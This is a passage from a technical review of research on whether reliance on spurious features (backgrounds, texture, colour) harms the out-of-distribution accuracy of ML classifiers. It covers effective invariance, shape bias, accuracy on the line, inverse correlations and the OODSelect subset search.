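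A third-party summary of the published paper gives lower OOD accuracies for XGBoost: 64.35% with causal features, 72.80% with arguably causal features and 72.90% with all features. The pattern is the same, but the advantage of all features over arguably causal ones shrinks to 0.1 points.

The sign consistency metric, defined in the section on measurement, measures how often each information term moves in its favourable direction as features are added. For variation, where the favourable direction is down, the five methods scored between 0.61 and 0.67, which chance could produce. These scores are therefore little evidence that representations became less dependent on the environment as features were added.

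Conditional informativeness, which should rise, was 0.89 for XGBoost, 0.78 for IRM, 0.75 for the neural network, 0.69 for group DRO and 0.64 for V-REx. Reddy and colleagues cite XGBoost's high score as a reason for its success. XGBoost and IRM are also the only methods that gained OOD accuracy from the final set of features. But IRM is about eight points less accurate out of distribution than the neural network, despite its higher score. Extra inputs, such as the reversing colour, also tend to raise conditional informativeness whether or not they help in a new environment. Concept shift scored 0.89 to 0.94, but that result is hard to trust because the estimates for the inputs include impossible values.

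## Studies that measure reliance directly across many models

A direct test of claim (a), that models with lower reliance have higher OOD accuracy, is to score many trained models for reliance and compare the scores with their OOD accuracy. Researchers who have done this with image classifiers report results ranging from correlations above 0.9 to no clear relation.

### Invariance to rotation and loss of colour

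The strongest correlations come from Deng and colleagues, who tested 150 ImageNet classifiers. Of these, 100 were trained only on ImageNet, 15 were also trained on large collections of unlabelled images, and 35 were first pre-trained on much larger datasets. The test data were ImageNet's validation set and seven OOD sets: three newer collections of similar photographs, sketches, artistic renditions, blurred photographs, and the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A. Deng and colleagues scored each model on each set with effective invariance (EI), which is high if a model confidently predicts the same class before and after an image is transformed.

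For rotation, EI had a correlation of 0.93 with accuracy on the validation set and 0.91 to 0.93 on three of the OOD sets. For colour removal, the correlation was 0.90 on the validation set, 0.87 on one of the newer collections and 0.94 on the artistic renditions. It stayed above 0.88 on the blurred photographs and ImageNet-A, where more than half of the models had accuracy below 20%, but the rank correlations there were only 0.70 to 0.86. The correlations were above 0.83 for both transformations in another 90 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs.

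EI needs no labels, so these results could help a developer choose a model for unlabelled data. They are weaker evidence for claim (a). The OOD sets differ from ImageNet in style, sharpness or difficulty rather than orientation, so expecting upright objects would not cause a model to make mistakes on them. The correlation for rotation was also just as strong on the validation set, where no spurious feature had changed. Colour is more relevant, because artistic renditions often have unusual colours, and the correlation for colour was highest on those images.

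Accurate models will also tend to have high EI whatever features they use, although EI uses no labels. A model that correctly classifies 80% of the original images and 70% of the rotated ones must give the same answer for at least 50% of the pairs. A weaker model has no such minimum, and its wrong answers can vary among a thousand classes.

Other measures of invariance gave different results. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between outputs before and after rotation had a correlation with accuracy of −0.86 on the validation set but only −0.30 to 0.13 on the three OOD sets. A negative correlation is expected because a larger divergence means less invariance. Agreement between predicted classes (one minus the flip rate) tracked OOD accuracy less closely than EI did, and the change in accuracy after rotation did not track it well.

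Deng and colleagues did not control for ID accuracy, and their published correlations are not enough to calculate how strongly EI would correlate with OOD accuracy if they had. Suppose EI has a correlation of 0.91 with OOD accuracy. If ID accuracy has a correlation of 0.8 with both, the partial correlation between EI and OOD accuracy is 0.75, but it drops to 0.08 if ID accuracy has a correlation of 0.95 with both.

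More training data may explain part of the pattern, since models trained on more images generally had higher EI and higher accuracy. Three ResNet-50s trained on extra data followed the overall trend on all three test sets, but fourteen trained with altered copies of the same images deviated from it on ImageNet-A. Deng and colleagues warn that networks designed to be invariant to rotation might not follow the trend either. Such networks would make a good test, because their invariance does not come from being better in general.

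### Dependence on backgrounds

Backgrounds are a more plausible spurious feature than orientation. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. They grouped the objects into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and vehicles. They measured reliance by the background gap, which is accuracy with backgrounds from the same class minus accuracy with backgrounds from random classes. Both conditions involve pasting, so visible edges around the object should affect them about equally.

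The study tested five models pre-trained on all of ImageNet and five trained only on the nine classes. It plotted trends but did not report correlations, so the correlations in the table are calculated from its published accuracies.

| | Pre-trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 5 | 5 |
| Background gap (points) | 6.0 to 13.6 | 12.6 to 22.0 |
| Correlation of gap with ID accuracy | −0.76 | −0.94 |
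| Same, without the least accurate model | −0.34 | −0.91 |

Models with higher ID accuracy generally had smaller gaps, but there were only five models, and the 95% interval for the first correlation runs from −0.98 to 0.38. Correlating the gap with accuracy on random backgrounds instead would be misleading, because that accuracy is part of the gap. The results suggest that models with higher ID accuracy rely less on backgrounds, but not that lower reliance improves OOD accuracy among models with the same ID accuracy.

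The more accurate models were less often misled by backgrounds, but they were also better at guessing the class from the background alone. Among the models trained on nine classes, accuracy on images without the object rose from 41.5% for the weakest model to 45.7% for the strongest.

Training data mattered more than these differences between architectures. A ResNet-50's gap was 6.0 points after training on ImageNet and 14.3 after training on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues tested whether finer classes or more images explained the difference, but found only small effects. Training on random backgrounds nearly removed the gap. It raised accuracy on random backgrounds by 17.3 points, as claim (b) predicts, but lowered accuracy on the original photographs.

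Newer models still depend on backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models, including vision transformers (which process an image as a grid of patches) and CLIP. They placed objects on backgrounds from photographs of increasingly unrelated classes. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower on the least related backgrounds than on the most related, and it declined in every model even after they controlled for the object's size and position. But the decline depends on the definition of relatedness. They used distances between classes inside trained classifiers, and distances based on a dictionary-like hierarchy of words gave a different curve.

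Some of the errors occurred even though the model had detected the object. In one vision transformer, many patches still pointed to the right class when the final prediction was wrong. Re-ranking the model's answers with this patch information raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the images used to develop the method. This result resembles the earlier finding that retraining the last layer is often enough, because in both cases the network had detected the core feature but given it too little weight.

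### Shape bias and damaged images

Researchers have studied texture more than any other suspected spurious feature. The texture of an elephant's skin helps to identify it in a photograph but is missing from a line drawing, which still shows its outline. The usual test of shape bias uses images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. The score is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture.

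An early study, *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), measured a preference for shape over colour in 15 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Networks with the same accuracy could differ in this preference. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that standard ImageNet networks classify images mostly by texture. Training on photographs repainted in the style of various artworks raised both shape bias and accuracy on noisy or blurred images, and many researchers concluded that the greater shape bias caused the higher accuracy.

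In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested that conclusion. They trained small networks on different kinds of altered images from 20 ImageNet classes, then fine-tuned them on ordinary photographs. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on undamaged photographs, so differences in ID accuracy could not explain the results. The table shows how many of 100 conflicting images each network classified by shape or by texture, and its average accuracy under 15 kinds of damage. Edge maps are outlines that software extracts from photographs.

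| Images used in training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on damaged images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 11 | 39 | 64.7 |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0 |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6 |
| Photographs blended with repainted edge maps | 22 | 13 | 79.0 |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly lowered accuracy on damaged images. The most accurate network gave fewer shape answers than any other except the one trained only on photographs. Repainting photographs in the style of other photographs from the same dataset worked almost as well as using artworks. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that repainting helps because it makes the training images more varied, and that the stronger shape bias is mostly a by-product.

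Across the six networks, accuracy on damaged images has a correlation of −0.04 with shape answers, 0.41 with the usual shape-bias ratio, and −0.58 with texture answers. Six networks are too few to distinguish any of these from zero, but the choice of measure clearly affects the result. The correlation with texture answers is the most relevant to claim (a), because texture is the suspected spurious feature, and it is negative, as claim (a) predicts. The experiment is therefore better evidence against the value of increasing shape use than against the value of reducing texture use.

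The network trained only on photographs also already had features useful for recognising blurred images. When Mummadi and colleagues used blurred images to adjust only the parameters that rescale its internal signals, its accuracy on such images rose from 43.0% to 77.3%.

### Shape bias in 48 networks of the same design

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested 48 ResNet-50s on several kinds of shift. The models differed only in training, and none had seen extra data. They measured rank correlations between shape bias and accuracy in four categories: ordinary ImageNet photographs, damaged or difficult photographs, images that change the style (such as sketches and renditions), and adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes designed to cause errors. They used a permutation test to check whether each correlation could be due to chance.

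Shape bias had a strong negative correlation with in-distribution accuracy. Its relation to out-of-distribution accuracy depended on how the networks had been trained. Among networks without adversarial training, those with a higher shape bias were moderately more accurate on sketches and renditions, but shape bias did not correlate significantly with accuracy in the other categories.

Adversarial training adds adversarial attacks to the training images. In one series of networks, stronger attacks first raised accuracy on renditions from about 36% to 41%, then lowered it to 35%. ImageNet accuracy fell from 76% to 55% over the same series. The best networks in this group had a shape bias of about 0.5, so they used shape and texture about equally.

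Gavrikov and Keuper report unadjusted correlations, which are useful for the practical question of which network is more accurate but may hide a benefit because they do not compare networks of equal ID accuracy. The network trained with the strongest attacks was 22 points less accurate than an ordinary network on ImageNet but almost as accurate on renditions (34.8% compared with 36.2%), which is high for a network with such low ID accuracy.

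Their accuracy table allows a comparison between networks with similar ID accuracy. Three of the networks were trained with one method that can discourage the use of texture, shape or both. It combines the shape of one image with the texture of another and assigns the label by shape, texture or a combination of the two. DeepAugment with AugMix distorts training images in many ways but does not specifically target shape.

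| Training | ImageNet (%) | Damaged images (%) | Renditions (%) | Sketches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2 | 41.1 | 36.2 | 24.1 |
| Labels follow texture | 75.3 | 41.8 | 36.8 | 24.3 |
| Labels follow shape | 76.2 | 47.6 | 40.6 | 27.9 |
| Labels combine both | 76.9 | 48.3 | 40.8 | 28.4 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 75.8 | 59.5 | 46.8 | 32.6 |

Training that favoured shape raised accuracy on all three OOD sets, and training that favoured texture hardly changed it. This supports claim (b). But training that rewarded both cues did slightly better than training that rewarded only shape, and training with the general distortions did much better than either.

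Gavrikov and Keuper also tested networks on photographs filtered to leave only fine detail, such as thin lines and grain. Networks that could classify more of these images tended to be more accurate in every category except adversarial attacks, even though people could barely recognise the images, which might suggest that fine detail is a spurious feature. The gains levelled off quickly, and the best network classified only 9% of the filtered images correctly. Performance on coarse detail, which humans find easier to use, had no meaningful correlation with accuracy except under adversarial attack.

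### Doubts about the shape-bias score

More recent work questions whether the usual score measures shape bias. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a model which recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. A model's score can therefore rise only because it has become worse at recognising textures. Many of the standard images are also hard to recognise, which the usual test hides by allowing only a few classes as answers. When standard convolutional networks could choose among all ImageNet classes, they identified the shape in only 4% of these images and the texture in 21%.

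Kim and colleagues built a replacement that scores shape and texture separately, using clearer images and all the classes. On these images, the same kinds of network recognised 46% of shapes and 63% of textures.

Shape-bias scores also depend on the background of the test images. In the standard images, the borrowed texture covers the whole picture, including the area around the object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the texture from that area. This raised the scores of ordinary networks by as much as training on repainted images had raised other networks' scores on the standard test.

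*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) suppresses shape, texture or colour in turn and measures how much accuracy falls, instead of using conflicting images. Networks trained on ordinary photographs depended mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, rather than on texture. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (2025) also measures shape bias without style transfer, in 43 image classifiers and 23 models that label each pixel.

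The older belief still appears in some new papers. *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites it as a reason to test its shape-based training method on 17 OOD datasets, where the method improved average accuracy. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that language guidance shifts image models from texture towards shape. Both methods change much else about what a model learns, so better features could cause both a higher shape bias and a higher OOD accuracy.

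Different measures of reliance can also move in opposite directions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) scored 326 ImageNet models on nine qualities, including shape bias and a background-swap measure they call object focus. Some of the networks had learned from unlabelled images and then received only a new final layer. These had a higher shape bias and higher OOD robustness than ordinary networks, but depended more on backgrounds.

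However, Hesse and colleagues define OOD robustness as OOD accuracy divided by ImageNet accuracy. These networks had lower ImageNet accuracy, so they could score higher on robustness without having higher OOD accuracy. Three of the five OOD sets also remove or replace texture, so a link between robustness and shape bias was likely from the start.

### General sensitivity in 12,000 networks

Most of these comparisons mix many training methods. In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) instead used ordinary training for about 12,000 networks, changing only settings such as the learning rate. They used three image datasets: rotated handwritten digits, PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and VLCS (photographs from four different collections). They then tested which measures predicted a network's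 error in an environment it had not seen.

The table shows rank correlations with OOD error, averaged over environments. The last two columns combine each measure with ID error, using either one formula for all environments or a separate formula for each.

| Measure | Alone | With ID error, one formula | With ID error, separate formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID error | 0.71 | | |
| Uncertainty of predictions on the new data | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
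| Sensitivity to small changes in the image | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| How easily features reveal the environment | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.75 |

Sensitivity to small changes is the closest of these measures to reliance, although it covers changes to any feature, core or spurious. Combining it with ID error raised the correlation with OOD error from 0.71 to 0.76 when a single formula was used. The larger improvement in the last column requires labelled data from each new environment to fit the formula, so a developer without such data could not achieve it. Results also varied widely around the average. Sensitivity alone had a correlation of 0.83 with OOD error on the rotated digits, but about zero on PACS and VLCS.

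The weak correlation in the last row fits the earlier example of cow breeds that differ between countries. Vedantam and colleagues give a simple case in which a classifier tells two environments apart perfectly and still labels examples from both correctly. Many methods try to make environments indistinguishable inside the network, but the weak correlation gives little reason to expect this to improve OOD accuracy.

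### Why the correlations differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Deng and colleagues compared classifiers ranging from small, older networks to very large ones pre-trained on hundreds of millions of images. When models differ that much in general quality, almost any sign of a good model can correlate with OOD accuracy. Mummadi and colleagues kept ID accuracy nearly constant and found no clear relation between shape bias and OOD accuracy. Gavrikov and Keuper compared models with the same architecture and no extra training data, which also reduced the differences in quality.

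But these studies also used different measures. EI rewards consistent and confident predictions, which accurate models tend to make more often. The shape-bias score excludes every image for which the model recognised neither cue, so it is a weak indicator of the model's general quality. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the models from that of the measure. Calculating EI for Gavrikov and Keuper's 48 networks would help separate the two, especially with a control for ID accuracy.

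The results also depend on the kind of shift. Models with a stronger shape bias were more accurate on sketches and renditions, which lack the usual textures, but not on damaged photographs. Insensitivity to small changes in the image predicted accuracy on rotated digits, but not on new artistic styles or new photograph collections. Claim (a) therefore has the most support when the measured feature changes in the new environment.

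Texture is not always spurious. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* found that models for satellite and aerial images depend more on texture than models for ordinary photographs do, while models for medical images depend more on colour. If a crop's texture looks the same in two regions, texture is a core feature for identifying it, and a model that relied on texture less would probably be less accurate in both regions.

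## What the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy shows

Measuring how much a model relies on spurious features takes special images or labels, but almost every study of distribution shift records ID and OOD accuracy, which provide indirect evidence. Spurious features raise accuracy where their training relation to the label holds and lower it where that relation reverses. If models differed mainly in how much they used these features, the models with the highest ID accuracy would have the lowest OOD accuracy, a pattern called accuracy on the inverse line. On most popular benchmarks, the models with the highest ID accuracy also have the highest OOD accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it looks for the conclusion many researchers drew from it, that harmful spurious features are rare in practice.

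### Accuracy on the line

In 2021, Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large neural networks. Using the probit transform, they plotted each model's accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution against its accuracy on data from another source. For most pairs of datasets, the points lay close to a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy that the line accounts for.

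| Training data and new data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, new photographs collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10, photographs taken from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet, new photographs collected in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, later years and the worst-served region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, new locations, pre-trained models | 66 | 0.881 |
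| Wildlife cameras, new locations, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data only moved it along the line. Even networks trained on 1% of CIFAR-10 fell on the same line as those trained on all of it.

There were exceptions to the linear pattern. On Camelyon17, the tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on images from an unseen hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this spread, and strong data augmentation only reduced it. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the pattern. Miller and colleagues left open whether raising ID accuracy is the only or best way to raise OOD accuracy.

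### How a straight line can hide harmful reliance

A simple calculation shows how little a positive correlation rules out. Suppose each model has a general quality *q* and a reliance on spurious features that shifts its accuracy by *v*, up in distribution and down out of distribution:

Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) = *q* + *v*

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = *q* − *v*

If *q* and *v* vary independently across models, with variances *Q* and *V*, then

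correlation of ID with OOD accuracy = (*Q* − *V*) / (*Q* + *V*)

ID and OOD accuracy are positively correlated whenever quality varies more than reliance. If the standard deviation of quality is three times that of reliance, the correlation is 0.8, even though reliance lowers OOD accuracy by as much as it raises ID accuracy. In the same collection of models, the correlation between reliance and OOD accuracy is −0.32 overall and −1 among models with equal ID accuracy. Claim (a), that models with lower reliance have higher OOD accuracy, is therefore true in this collection, but a scatter plot of ID and OOD accuracy would not show it.

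Claim (b), that making a given model less reliant raises its OOD accuracy, can be true even if all models fall exactly on a line, because reliance that they all share lowers the whole line without adding scatter. For example, if every model has *v* = 0.3, OOD accuracy is an exact function of ID accuracy and the correlation is 1. A model with 95% ID accuracy then scores 85% out of distribution, but without its reliance it would score 91% on both.

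Very tight lines do give some evidence about how models differ. If quality and reliance on spurious features were independent, an R² of 0.996 would require quality to vary about 32 times as much as reliance. So on the new ImageNet photographs, at least one of three things must be true: reliance hardly matters for that shift, the models all rely on spurious features to a similar degree, or reliance rises or falls with quality. The first seems likely because the test set was meant to copy the original, but ID and OOD accuracy alone cannot show which of the three are true.

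### Models that improve in one environment and get worse in another

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) suspected that earlier studies had missed negative correlations because of the models they compared. A large study by Florian Wenzel and colleagues had found datasets with no clear trend, but none where models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues tested a different collection of models on Camelyon17, one of the datasets with no clear trend.

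They took ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer many times for one to ten passes through the data. This gave 1,000 classifiers. They then trained 24,000 more with an added penalty. It works on 24 copies of the last layer at once and adds up, over all pairs of copies, the dot product

∇g₁(h) · ∇g₂(h)

where h is the frozen representation of an image and ∇g is the direction in which a copy's output is most sensitive. The penalty is high when two copies respond to the same features, so training pushes them towards different ones.

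In almost all ten networks, longer ordinary training raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy. The classifiers trained with the penalty covered a wider range and showed the pattern more clearly, with OOD accuracy rising with ID accuracy to a peak and then falling. The two-feature model produces the same curve when the spurious feature is weaker at test but still useful. Adding weight to that feature raises OOD accuracy up to a point and then lowers it, while ID accuracy keeps rising.

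When Teney and colleagues pooled the ten networks and kept only the classifiers from the tenth pass, the negative trend disappeared. These classifiers formed a vertical band, with similar ID accuracy but very different OOD accuracy, as in the earlier studies. Overall OOD accuracy varied so much between networks that it hid the trend within each.

Teney and colleagues also found inverse correlations, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets, this time without the diversity penalty. On Waterbirds and on a dataset of research papers from different years, the training pass with the highest ID accuracy was usually not the one with the highest OOD accuracy. A comparison that chooses models by ID accuracy therefore discards models that gave up some ID accuracy for higher OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues criticise *Spawrious* on this ground. *Spawrious* reported no correlation between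 the two accuracies, but it had tuned every method to an ID accuracy of 98% or 99%, which left almost no variation to correlate.

Teney and colleagues explain the trade-off with a linear regression on stable and spurious features. In its simplest form, the target is *y* = *x* + noise, and the spurious feature is *y* plus independent noise. If all the noise has variance 1 in training, adding the spurious feature cuts the squared error from 1 to 0.5. If the feature's noise has standard deviation α in a new environment, the error becomes (1 + α²)/4, which exceeds 1 once α is above 1.73. The formula in the paper's main text is for a regression refitted to the OOD data, where an extra feature could never raise the error, but the conclusion is right for a model that keeps its training weights.

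These experiments show that ID accuracy is not always a safe guide to OOD accuracy. They are less informative about spurious features, because Teney and colleagues did not measure which features the classifiers used. Longer training could lower OOD accuracy by making the classifiers rely more on the staining typical of the training hospitals, or by making them overfit those hospitals' images in some other way.

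### Label noise and irrelevant features

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) argues that label noise can make the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative if the data also contain many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the correct label. A model can memorise a wrong label only by using the nuisance features, because the core features indicate the correct one.

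Their lower bound applies to a linear classifier that computes a weighted sum of features and answers "positive" if the sum is above zero. The new environment adds a random shift to the nuisance features and leaves the core features alone. The bound needs three conditions:

- Each of the *m* nuisance features that the classifier uses has a weight between τ and M in absolute value.
- The average shift pushes against these weights. Its effect on the score is at least γ times their total size, in the negative direction.
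- No positive score is larger than τγ*m*, so the shift can overcome it.

If *C* is the largest positive score and σ measures the randomness of the shift, then an example that the classifier labels positive changes to negative with probability at least

1 − exp( −*m*(τγ − *C*/*m*)² / (2σ²M²) )

With weights of 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and *C* = 1, the bound is 0 for 20 nuisance features, 71% for 40 and 96% for 60. Many nuisance features can therefore do great damage together even if each has a small weight. The bound covers only one class, because a shift that lowers every score leaves negative predictions negative. Sanyal and colleagues extend it to mixtures of shifts that hurt both classes.

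The theorem applies to one classifier at a time, so the evidence for a negative correlation comes from experiments. In a simulation with one core feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% wrong labels, more training data raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to fit. With clean labels, more data raised both, as it did in Miller and colleagues' experiments.

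A shift in a random direction would rarely meet the condition on direction. In the simulation, the correlation was negative when the angle between the shift and the direction most harmful to the classifier was below 45 degrees, and it became positive as the angle approached 90. With 299 nuisance features, a random shift would almost always be within 10 degrees of a right angle to the harmful direction. A shift in a spurious feature is much more likely to align with the harmful direction, because the model learns the feature's correlation with the label in training and the new environment then weakens or reverses it.

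The image experiments fit this reading. On a version of ColoredMNIST, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy correlated positively at low noise and negatively at high noise among networks trained until they fitted every label. Sanyal and colleagues then trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the type of building or land use correlated with the region.

| Labels | Training | Correlation of ID with OOD accuracy |
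|---|---|---|
| Clean | Fits every label | Positive |
| Noisy | Fits every label | Negative |
| Noisy | Stops short of fitting every label | Positive, but weaker than with clean labels |

They also found that the correlation turned negative in these image datasets only when noise, memorisation and a spurious feature were all present. On ColoredMNIST, noise also contributes in a simpler way. It limits the accuracy of any model that uses only shape, so models reach higher ID accuracy mainly by using colour. This cannot explain the satellite results, where the correlation stayed positive in networks trained on the same noisy labels that did not memorise them.

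The noise in the satellite experiment was extreme, affecting each label with a probability of 0.5. Few datasets are that noisy, so the experiment is better evidence that the mechanism exists than that it is common. Still, it implies that a developer who cleans the labels or stops training early may lower a model's reliance on spurious features without knowing what they are.

### Which shifts can reveal reliance

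Another response to accuracy on the line is to blame the benchmarks. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) work out the exact conditions under which a shift exposes a model's use of spurious features. They call a benchmark misspecified if its shift does not meet these conditions. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives such a condition in words: the non-causal correlation must reverse in the new environment, or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise.

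A smaller change is not enough, because a weakened feature can still be worth using, as in the two-feature model. This would help explain why ordinary training often gives the highest OOD accuracy on popular benchmarks.

When the shift is strong enough, using the spurious feature raises ID accuracy and lowers OOD accuracy. If one model uses the core feature better and another relies more on the spurious one, they can then have the same ID accuracy but very different OOD accuracy, so no single line relating the two accuracies fits both models.

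ColoredMNIST meets the condition because the link between colour and label reverses at test time, but results on it still depend on the choice of environments. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) found that adding an environment where colour agreed with the label 70% of the time left accuracy in the worst environment far below the median. Adding one where colour was mostly reversed made that gap much smaller. An average over environments can therefore be high simply because most of them share the training correlation.

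Salaudeen and colleagues found that most of the widely used datasets fail the audit because they still show accuracy on the line, including many of the image datasets in DomainBed and in WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts. They suggest looking for better datasets in natural interventions such as a pandemic, which can break correlations that ordinary data collection preserves. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), Salaudeen says that assuming accuracy on the line is problematic for X-rays of collapsed lungs, since a model may rely on the chest tube used in treatment. Salaudeen and colleagues also found that spurious correlations were a concern in CivilComments, the collection of online comments.

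The correlation is an imperfect test of whether a benchmark meets the condition. In the earlier calculation, reliance on the spurious feature was fully harmful, yet the correlation was 0.8 because the models differed so much in quality. An auditor who used those models would wrongly reject the benchmark. A fairer audit would compare models with similar ID accuracy but different training, or add models built to ignore the suspected feature.

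### Whether the hypothesis can still fail

On benchmarks with accuracy on the line, models that do better in distribution also do better out of distribution. If we exclude all of these benchmarks, the claim that relying on spurious features harms out-of-distribution generalisation could become impossible to refute, because a defender could dismiss any such result as coming from the wrong kind of benchmark.

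Whether this objection succeeds depends on how researchers classify the benchmark. If they keep only datasets where the correlation is weak or negative, finding that ID accuracy is a poor guide on those datasets proves nothing, because they selected the datasets for that property. But researchers can often check the underlying condition in the data before they train any model. They can count how often waterbirds appear on land in each environment, or how many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a tube. If a dataset meets the condition, they can then test the prediction that models with lower measured reliance on the feature will be more accurate out of distribution. The prediction would fail if models that ignored tubes did no better on patients without them.

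Researchers can also test claim (a) on benchmarks chosen because ID and OOD accuracy are weakly correlated, as long as they measure reliance on spurious features separately. The weak correlation shows only that something other than ID accuracy affects how well the models do OOD. On Camelyon17, models that differ only in their random starting weights can differ widely in OOD accuracy, but we don't yet know whether the models that rely less on staining do better.

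If popular benchmarks contain no harmful shift in spurious features, as the misspecification argument holds, then its supporters must accept that some realistic changes of hospital, camera or year contain none either. ID accuracy is then a reasonable guide for a developer whose deployment resembles one of those benchmarks. We can't tell from the theory or the audit how often deployment looks more like the collapsed-lung data.

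### Searching a benchmark for the opposite pattern

A benchmark that shows accuracy on the line overall may still contain many examples on which better ID models do worse. Gal Kaplun and colleagues had already found one such set of images for CIFAR-10 classifiers, called CIFAR-10-Neg. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen and colleagues search for these examples systematically, with a method called OODSelect:

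1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the ID data and record each one's ID accuracy.
2. Test every model on every OOD example and record whether it is right.
3. Give each OOD example a selection weight between 0 and 1, and compute each model's accuracy on the weighted examples.
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise *corr* + λ(*S* − Σ weights)², where *corr* is the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the selection. The second term keeps the selection close to a chosen size *S*.
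5. Measure the correlation again with models that played no part in the selection.

They use 60% of the models to choose the examples, 20% to choose settings and the remaining 20% for the final measurement. They repeat the search for many subset sizes and recommend the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or below.

The paper's most striking result comes from chest X-rays. The models learned from four collections to tell whether an X-ray shows any abnormality, and the OOD data were 71,433 images from a fifth. Across models, ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 on the full OOD set but −0.60 on a selection of 55,000 of its images. The paper's detailed results instead list −0.46 for a selection of that size, and −0.83 for 50,000 images, still 70% of the set.

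On Terra Incognita, a dataset of wildlife camera photographs, the correlation was 0.89 on all images from an unseen location but −0.77 on a selection of 1,000 (16%) of them. The selected photographs included partly hidden bobcats and infrared images, while those left out included bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight.

The next table, based on the detailed results, covers the largest subset of each dataset that met the threshold. The last column gives the correlation on a set of the same size, made up of the examples that models most often got wrong.

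| Dataset | Pearson, full OOD set | Largest subset (share of full set) | Pearson, subset | Spearman, subset | Pearson, most misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| VLCS | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
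| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 | −0.22 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Salaudeen and colleagues write that rank correlations leave their conclusions unchanged, which is true for the X-rays and CivilComments. But the rank correlation is positive for the subsets from PACS and one Camelyon17 hospital, and only −0.22 for the 1,000 wildlife photographs, so a few extreme models probably account for some of the negative figures. There is little sign of a hidden negative pattern in PACS, where the models had to recognise sketches. This fits the earlier finding that PACS mainly tests unfamiliar styles, not changed correlations.

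### What a selected subset can prove

On some examples, models with higher ID accuracy tend to do worse. A search through tens of thousands of examples is bound to find some negative correlations, but these also appeared in held-out models, which would not happen if each model's errors fell at random. Random subsets had correlations close to those of the full sets, and selections of different sizes overlapped more than expected by chance. The negative correlation also held when the models used for selection and for testing had different architectures.

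It is harder to establish why they do worse, but Salaudeen and colleagues can largely rule out a trade-off between classes for the X-rays. If models with higher ID accuracy answered "abnormal" more often, they would do worse on normal X-rays, and a search could find the pattern just by choosing normal ones. But 39% of the selected images are normal, compared with 38% of the full set.

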